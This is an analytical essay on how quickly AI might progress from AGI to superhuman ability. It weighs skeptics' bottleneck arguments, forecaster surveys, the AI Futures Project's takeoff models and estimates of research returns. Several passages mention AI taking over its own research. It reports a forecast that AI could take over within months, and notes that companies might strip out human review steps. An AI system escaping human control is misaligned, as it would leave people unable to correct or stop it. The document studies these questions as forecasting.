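The spending behind recent progress can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $40 billion a year. The company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, another Epoch AI analysis, puts the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and concludes that continued scaling would require an even faster expansion of computing capacity and "dramatic economic changes". If AGI is still several years away, much of the growth that the steady view counts on may be over before AGI arrives.

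MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes no growth in training compute, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. They also think training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them. AGI might help pay for this growth, because more capable AI earns companies more money to spend on chips.

If training compute stopped growing but efficiency kept tripling, AI would gain about 7 ECI points a year, and the 42 points would take six years instead of three. It might take even longer, because efficiency might improve more slowly once training runs stop growing. Efficiency rose an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Much of the rest came from algorithms that help more as training runs get bigger.

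The other doubt is whether higher scores mean more real ability. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. Anthropic replies that every ability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

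Those examples still come mostly from software, where a company can run the code and see if it works. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work that is harder to check. In that case, the ECI could keep rising steadily without AI becoming superhuman within several years, because superhuman AI has to excel in most fields.

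## The view that it would take decades or not happen

Other researchers think AI would need decades to get from AGI to far beyond human ability, or that "far beyond human ability" isn't a clear idea. Few of them dismiss AI, and some think AGI could come soon. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the claim they dispute into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world almost as soon as they arrive. Several well-known objections mainly concern the third prediction, so a person who accepts them can still expect superhuman AI within a few years of AGI.

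### Limits outside the AI

The best-known skeptical essay is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity, which took decades to change the economy, and they expect AI to take decades too. Somebody has to invent a method, somebody has to build a useful product with it, and then organizations have to adopt the product and rearrange their work around it. A smarter model does little to speed up that last stage in an organization such as a hospital.

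Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI has to learn many things through slow real-world experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop: better cars drove more, collected more data and became better still. But this took over two decades because errors on real roads are dangerous. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may run them.

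In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they apply this to recursive self-improvement, which they don't think will lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They don't predict that AI ability will hit a wall, so they say a new model shouldn't change anyone's mind about their view, whether it is disappointing or impressive.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion, gives the fullest reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that for an intelligence explosion the users who matter are the AI companies. These companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. The group also points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. In its view, self-driving cars took two decades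 because current AI needs far more data than a person does, and better AI might not need as much.

The point about AI companies is convincing, because a company can use AI in its own research without any hospital or regulator adopting it. The point about data answers only part of the objection, because some experiments are slow even when they produce little data. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, even a brilliant researcher has to wait five years to see them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a stronger case about medicine than about programming or mathematics.

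The economy of 2026 has so far fit this view. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted that US growth was average and unemployment was below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the view as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously, though he isn't "losing sleep over it".

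### Whether superhuman AI is a coherent idea

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the concept of superintelligence itself, which they call "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They argue that intelligence has no clear definition that works across species and can't be measured on a single scale. They would rather discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people get most of their power from tools, and AI is another tool, so better AI also lets people do more.

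"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes two testable predictions: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, and that it will not do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think luck plays such a large part in these tasks that the best human teams, with simple software, are already close to the best possible performance.

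The AI Futures Project answers the argument about definitions by citing a 2017 parody paper that used the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though size has no single definition and a long, thin snake could count as either larger or smaller. The group also sees no reason for the limits of performance to coincide with the best that humans have done so far. An observer in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found "superforecasters" who did better, and then found ways to combine many people's forecasts.

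Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never said human performance was fixed. They argue that people will forecast better as their data and tools improve, and that AI should be compared with people who have those tools. The outcome then depends on which tools people may use. If they may use the AI itself, AI alone can beat them only when their involvement makes the result worse, so superhuman AI becomes almost impossible by definition. If they may use only simple software, anyone can test whether AI beats them.

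The definition of superhuman AI given at the start doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. We can compare AI with the best people in each field and count the fields where AI is better. The objection about coherence is stronger against writers who imagine intelligence as one quantity that rises without limit.

### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, made a related argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In his view, a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and most human intelligence resides in civilization. "Currently, our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck", Chollet wrote. If he is right, a better brain in the same environment would gain much less than Good's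 argument suggests.

His other argument is that exponentially growing effort in science has produced only linear progress. Mind Matters (2018) reported that he expected intelligence to grow the same way, with help from AI but without an explosion.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's mockery of the belief that intelligence gives its owners "almost supernatural capabilities to shape their environment". Yudkowsky wrote that the phrase describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. A chimpanzee with access to a university library would not become a scientist, so the brain matters as well as the environment. AI also starts with much of the environment Chollet had in mind, because developers train it on the written record of human civilization.

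Chollet's point about linear progress is better, but it doesn't imply that progress after AGI would be slow. Suppose science advances by one step each time research effort doubles. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so a step takes about 18 years. If the number of AI researchers grew 7.5-fold a year, as in the lower estimate for the years after AGI, a step would take about four months. Progress would still be linear, but about 50 times as fast. This assumes that AI researchers are as good as human ones and don't run short of other resources, such as compute for experiments.

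Thompson quotes a more recent remark by Chollet that AI can't yet do any job from 2022 "end-to-end", even translation or customer support. That is weak evidence about what would happen after AGI, because AGI could do nearly all such jobs.

### Weak links

Economists have a more exact version of the argument about bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, then sits idle until somebody decides which matrix to invert next. Jones calls slow steps like this decision "weak links" because they limit the whole process however fast the other steps become.

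Amdahl's law gives the size of this limit. If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour project instant, a researcher finishes projects 10 times as fast and no faster. In general:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share done by AI ÷ speed of the AI)

The last column of the table replaces instant AI with AI that works 30 times as fast as a person, the speed Davidson and Houlden assumed.

| Share of the work that AI does | Hours left for a person, out of 100 | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 30 times as fast |
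|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 times | 7.7 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times | 23 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 times | 29 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit | 30 times |

From the first row to the second, AI takes over only nine more hours, but the limit rises from 10 times to 100. The last few tasks therefore matter far more than you would expect from their share of the work. Once AI does all the work, this limit disappears, and the pace depends on how fast the AI works and on what else the research needs, such as compute.

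Weak links across the economy could delay the gains from AI for a long time. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is set below 1, so a shortage of any one task limits total output. In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

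Their history of automation supports both sides. They estimate that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023. Improving the machines would have achieved little without also giving them new tasks. The estimate relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated each year.

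Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts. The two camps can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about when AI will automate the last tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) compares Jones's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, with the blogger's own forecast of at least 30%. Much of the difference comes from the blogger's earlier date for automation.

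After AGI, there is no more dispute about when most intellectual work will be automated, because AGI can already do nearly all of it. The remaining weak links would be mostly physical, such as building factories, plus the few intellectual tasks AGI can't do. Physical weak links can hold down economic growth for decades while AI keeps getting better at intellectual work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes the same distinction in discussing Jones, whose argument allows for very rapid growth in AI ability. Jones warns that weak links might delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, since an AI that is superhuman only at programming could help a criminal hack the financial system.

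### The tasks that resist automation

The hardest parts of AI research to automate may be the ones that nobody writes down. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, describes how a brilliant researcher gets an idea for a new direction, refines it for months, wins over colleagues and persuades managers to give it compute. Ball wrote in February 2026 that models often "fall down altogether" at coming up with interesting hypotheses, and he thought the office politics would be much harder to automate than the coding.

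Narayanan makes this a general rule. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can give it to AI, and their own role shrinks to the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize but still essential. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's data about its own automation, he warned against equating delegating tasks with automating research, or automating research with faster progress. He observed that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but that these companies still need people and ship products only moderately faster. Anthropic's chart showed 0% of work at the highest level of automation.

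Some mathematicians and computer scientists reacted similarly to Anthropic's earlier claims. Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University told Scientific American that more AI-written code showed the technology was helpful, but that it wasn't "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

Ball asks whether models need great ideas of their own to speed up research. He imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small efficiency gains and 200 look for entirely new approaches. AI could take over much of the 800's work and let the 200 test ideas they never had time for. People would still have to choose the directions, which would limit the pace of research, but they would find out much sooner which ones work. Research could therefore go considerably faster than it does now.

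A company in a race could also deliberately remove some of the human steps, such as review, if they slow research down. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and he suggests regulating the fully closed loop in which AI would no longer need them. He and Kapoor call their theory "as much a prescription as a prediction". That makes it less reassuring as a forecast, because the bottleneck depends partly on companies choosing to keep it.

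### Losses in every round

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, accepts that AI is already improving AI. But in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that friction will use up more and more of the gains, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

Part of the friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. During his PhD, people were very excited about software that would design AI models automatically, but the software never changed his job.

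More agents also bring diminishing gains. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but few people can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. Finally, people will keep deciding who gets the compute. He doubts any company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments entirely on their own.

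Friction that takes a constant share of each gain slows exponential growth but doesn't make it linear. Suppose each round of improvement would make AI 50% better without friction. After ten rounds, it would be 58 times as good. If friction takes half of every gain, AI improves by 25% a round and is still 9 times as good after ten rounds. For progress to be linear, friction has to take a growing share of the gain. If that share rises from half in the first round to 85% in the tenth, so that each round adds a quarter of the starting level, AI ends up 3.5 times as good. Lambert expects friction to grow in this way, but his evidence comes from a period in which people supervise the agents.

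In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, which fits Lambert's account. Their finding that the figure has been rising does not fit it.

Even if Lambert is right, superhuman AI might not be far away. He thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers, and he gives no date for anything beyond that. The ECI has been rising in roughly a straight line, and the view that steady progress would be enough only requires that trend to continue for a few more years. His argument is much more damaging to the view that better software would produce superhuman AI within a year.

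### Slow before AGI, perhaps fast afterward

Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, three former Epoch AI researchers who founded the start-up Mechanize, are skeptical for another reason. In 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued that AI would create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and that automating research would matter much less. They thought research needs such a broad mix of abilities that an AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs. Erdil also expected that AI would not be able to fully replace remote workers for decades.

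Chan and colleagues expect the opposite order. The evidence so far supports their view, because AI has changed work at AI companies far more than at most other firms. But much of that change is in writing code, which is only part of research, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right about research as a whole.

Their argument is mostly about how long it takes to reach AGI. Jones and Tonetti list a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu among works that raise the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates the production of goods and ideas. If AGI arrived only after AI had spread through the whole economy, AI companies would have robots and much more money to build chip factories and power plants, so progress after AGI could be faster than if AGI arrived tomorrow.

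## What researchers and forecasters expect

Forecasters have said much more about when AGI will arrive than about how long AI would then take to become superhuman. Their predicted dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Yet a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites, together implied a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

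These dates don't show which of the three views a person holds. One researcher might expect AGI in 2047 and superhuman AI in 2048, while another expects AGI in 2030 and superhuman AI in 2060. Their views on whether AI will take over AI research, and how much faster progress would then be, are more useful.

### Company staff and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked the researchers whether they expected an intelligence explosion that would eventually continue without people.

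Field and colleagues don't report how many of their 25 participants said yes. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as a shortage of compute or data. At least 11 people therefore both saw automating AI research as a severe and urgent risk and had technical doubts about explosive growth.

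Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then gradually takes over the rest of AI research. Most of the frontier-company staff thought this path was clear and that ordinary improvements would be enough. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current models could produce a truly groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can recognize such an idea in advance, but a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. One company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden takeoff.

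Company staff said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. They also discuss recursive self-improvement at work with their leaders' encouragement, while an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The difference in views may come partly from better information, since company staff see models before anyone else. It probably also comes from selection, since believers leave universities to join the companies, and from the companies' need to impress investors.

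The interviews are more useful for learning why researchers hold their views than for estimating how many hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who think the subject is silly were probably less likely to spend an hour discussing it. The team found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations from earlier participants.

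### The odds of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 8 people with experience in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects. The respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

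If effective compute grew 12-fold a year in those six years, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold (12³) in each of the two years to meet this threshold. The AI experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%.

Both groups thought it unlikely, but their answers are only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the two years had to end before 2029. Someone who expected AGI in 2032 and an explosion a month later would have given a probability close to zero. Forethought's estimate of about 60% for three years of progress in one year can't be compared with these numbers, because it assumes that AI has already taken over AI research. The view that steady progress would be enough for AI to far surpass humans doesn't require any acceleration.

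METR also asked how certain discoveries would change the forecasts. If tests showed AI beating human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, while the AI experts' would rise only from 20% to 20.5%. The AI experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

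The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts gave a median chance of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling within a year. The superforecasters gave each event less than 0.5%, and assuming a tenfold acceleration of AI didn't close the gap. They cited physical and technical barriers, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

METR calls the results "suggestive" because the sample was small. On several questions, answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts also don't represent AI researchers in general, since only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

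### Clark's 60%

In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. His dates are close to OpenAI's target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Clark relies mostly on public test results. In one test, a model must speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. On a harder test, in which AI systems fine-tune small models, the best systems achieved about half the improvement that human experts did.

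Clark gives 2027 a lower chance because he thinks AI research needs some creativity, which AI hasn't yet shown in a major way. He also thinks that because most progress comes from patient engineering, AI could improve itself without much creativity, though more slowly. If his forecast hasn't come true by the end of 2028, he will conclude that today's approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. The forecast covers only the start of the process, and he gives no figure for how quickly superhuman AI would follow.

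### AI 2027 and its successors

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario" rather than a median forecast.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculate how quickly AI could progress from matching the best human coders to superintelligence. They assume that AI matches those coders in March 2027, and they divide the rest of the path into three gaps between milestones. For each gap, they estimate how long people would need to cross it with no help from AI and no additional compute. They then estimate how many times faster AI would make software progress at each milestone.

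| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: as good as the best human at the coding in AI research, but faster and cheaper | 5 times | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all of AI research | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 |
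| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every intellectual task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

Closing the first gap would take four years of human work. That work would take about ten months at 5 times the speed and two months at 25 times. The speed-up rises from 5 to 25 times as the work proceeds, and the simulation gives a median of about four months.

The median for the whole chain is about a year, but it is very uncertain. The 80% interval for how long people would take to close the last gap without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which covers all three views. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

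In December 2025, the group replaced this chain of separate guesses with a single model that gives a central role to research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Progress can accelerate without more compute if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the median inputs, taste improves too slowly for that. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the last. In the old model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations.

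The model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation, and a 43% chance within three years, using inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. AGI would probably arrive between full coding automation and superintelligence, so the chances of superintelligence within one or three years of AGI should be at least as high.

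The new model's forecast for full coding automation is also three to five years later than the old model's. Most of the change came from correcting the old model's false assumption that software research doesn't get harder over time, and little came from new evidence about AI.

The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, the AI Futures Project left its dates almost unchanged but lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most software improvements. It also said its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

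### The November 2026 revision

METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone substantially slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which is a stricter standard than AGI.

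Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the second forecast. METR studied AI research inside one company, and many skeptics already accept that AI may take over that research. They doubt the next step, because AI may need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly. He argues that METR's findings shouldn't change these skeptics' minds. He is right, and the objection also applies to Clark's forecast and the METR survey, since both concern AI research, not medicine or law.

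In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for gradual progress, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano always expected growth to accelerate eventually, so he may have changed his mind more about when it will happen than about how.

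Mowshowitz warns that people who argue about "timelines" often mean different events, such as the automation of AI research, the arrival of superhuman AI, or the point after which people can no longer change the outcome.

### How good the forecasts have been

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded its specific predictions about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and by August the group put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them.

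| Prediction | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

Some of the grades are debatable. For example, the time horizon of coding agents grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the scenario's model, but at 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error. The predictions for 2025 also covered only the period before the scenario's acceleration, so even perfect grades wouldn't show that the later part is realistic.

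Most other forecasters predicted slower progress than *AI 2027* did, and their forecasts were less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

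This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8%, although their mistakes were about test scores and revenue, not the speed of AI research. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far. The company leaders have a better record, but they still have an interest in making AI look powerful. The AI Futures Project also has an interest in the debate, because it wants companies and governments to pause or slow frontier development.

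No one has a track record of forecasting the step from AGI to superhuman AI, because it hasn't happened. The closest forecasts anyone has been able to check are of how much AI speeds up AI progress, and the AI Futures Project's were badly wrong over a very short period. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

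## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI researchers multiply

In many fields, each advance takes more research than the one before. According to Chan and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labor to keep progress at the same rate, because researchers made the easiest discoveries first.

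A trend can therefore stay steady only because research effort keeps growing. AI software probably follows the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies implying that a fixed number of human researchers would improve algorithms more and more slowly. The dispute is about whether, once AI does the research, the AI workforce would grow faster than the research gets harder.

### The condition for acceleration

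Chan and colleagues describe this race with an equation that economists use for innovation in general. A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labor, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportion by which software improves in a month or a year:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7), for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

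While people do the research, progress stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research labor then pays for λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is no longer independent of A. If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A in the growth rate, and leaving out a constant, gives:

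growth rate = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to r being above 1, the exponent is positive and software improves faster as it gets better. If λ is smaller than β, each improvement slows down the next one. In both cases, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

The step from A to E is safest when an improvement makes AI cheaper to run. Many improvements instead make training more efficient, and companies use them to build smarter AI rather than to run more copies. To keep the equation, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

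### Three cases

The table shows how long software would take to double nine times, a 512-fold gain, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The accelerating case uses Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, which are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) made for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| | λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Gain in the first year | Length of the ninth doubling | Total for nine doublings |
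|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 13-fold | About 2 weeks | About 17 months |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | Equally long | 6-fold | 4.5 months | About 40 months |
| Slowing | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 123% as long | 5-fold | About 2 years | About 9 years |

The value of r makes little difference at first. After a year, software in the steady case has improved only slightly more than in the slowing case. But the slowing case reaches its ninth doubling more than five years after the steady case does.

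All three cases start at today's pace. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption was that software progress would become eight times as fast when AI takes over the research. With that speedup, every duration in the table would be an eighth as long, and even the slowing case would reach a 512-fold gain in about 13 months.

The accelerating case reaches infinity after about 19 months, so the equation must stop holding before then. Chan and colleagues give two reasons: researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and chip speed is limited.

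Even while the equation holds, r determines only whether progress accelerates. How sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. The λ of 1.40 in the accelerating case is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio of the two is still roughly right.

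The next table keeps the ratio at 1.39 and varies λ. Its last row uses 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median for λ, which they called p.

| λ, with r kept at 1.39 | Each doubling, compared with the last | Nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 76% as long | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 82% as long | 21 months | 23 months |
| 0.7 | 87% as long | 25 months | 32 months |
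| 0.3 | 94% as long | 32 months | 6 years |

Chan and colleagues' result changes little if λ is 1. But if λ is 0.3, software would need 40 doublings, a trillion-fold improvement, before progress became ten times as fast, and it would probably reach its limits first. A reader can therefore accept their estimate of r but reject their estimate that progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

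When r is below 1, a higher λ makes progress slow down faster. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, each doubling took 35% longer than the last. Progress slowed more there than in the example above because they set λ at 1.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work, because the same ratio applies to human research. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software doubles every 9 months and effort doubles every 12 months, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

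Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They based software progress on existing estimates of how fast the compute needed for training had fallen. They measured research effort by counting the papers listed under each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic work. Because they had only an average rate of software progress for each field, rather than yearly measurements, they used a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values.

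The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data there are consistent with either slowing or accelerating progress.

Older Epoch AI estimates, collected by Forethought's Eth and Davidson, vary even more. The central estimates of r are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.4 for image recognition, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but the wide range suggests that r depends on the kind of software and that its value for today's language models might not apply to a new kind of AI.

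Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3 and 0.85. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute made up about two-thirds of research spending, so they give it two-thirds of the weight. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, a rate of 1.1:

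growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r ≈ 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer from a similar calculation. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. The estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which gives values of r from 0.37 to 2.1.

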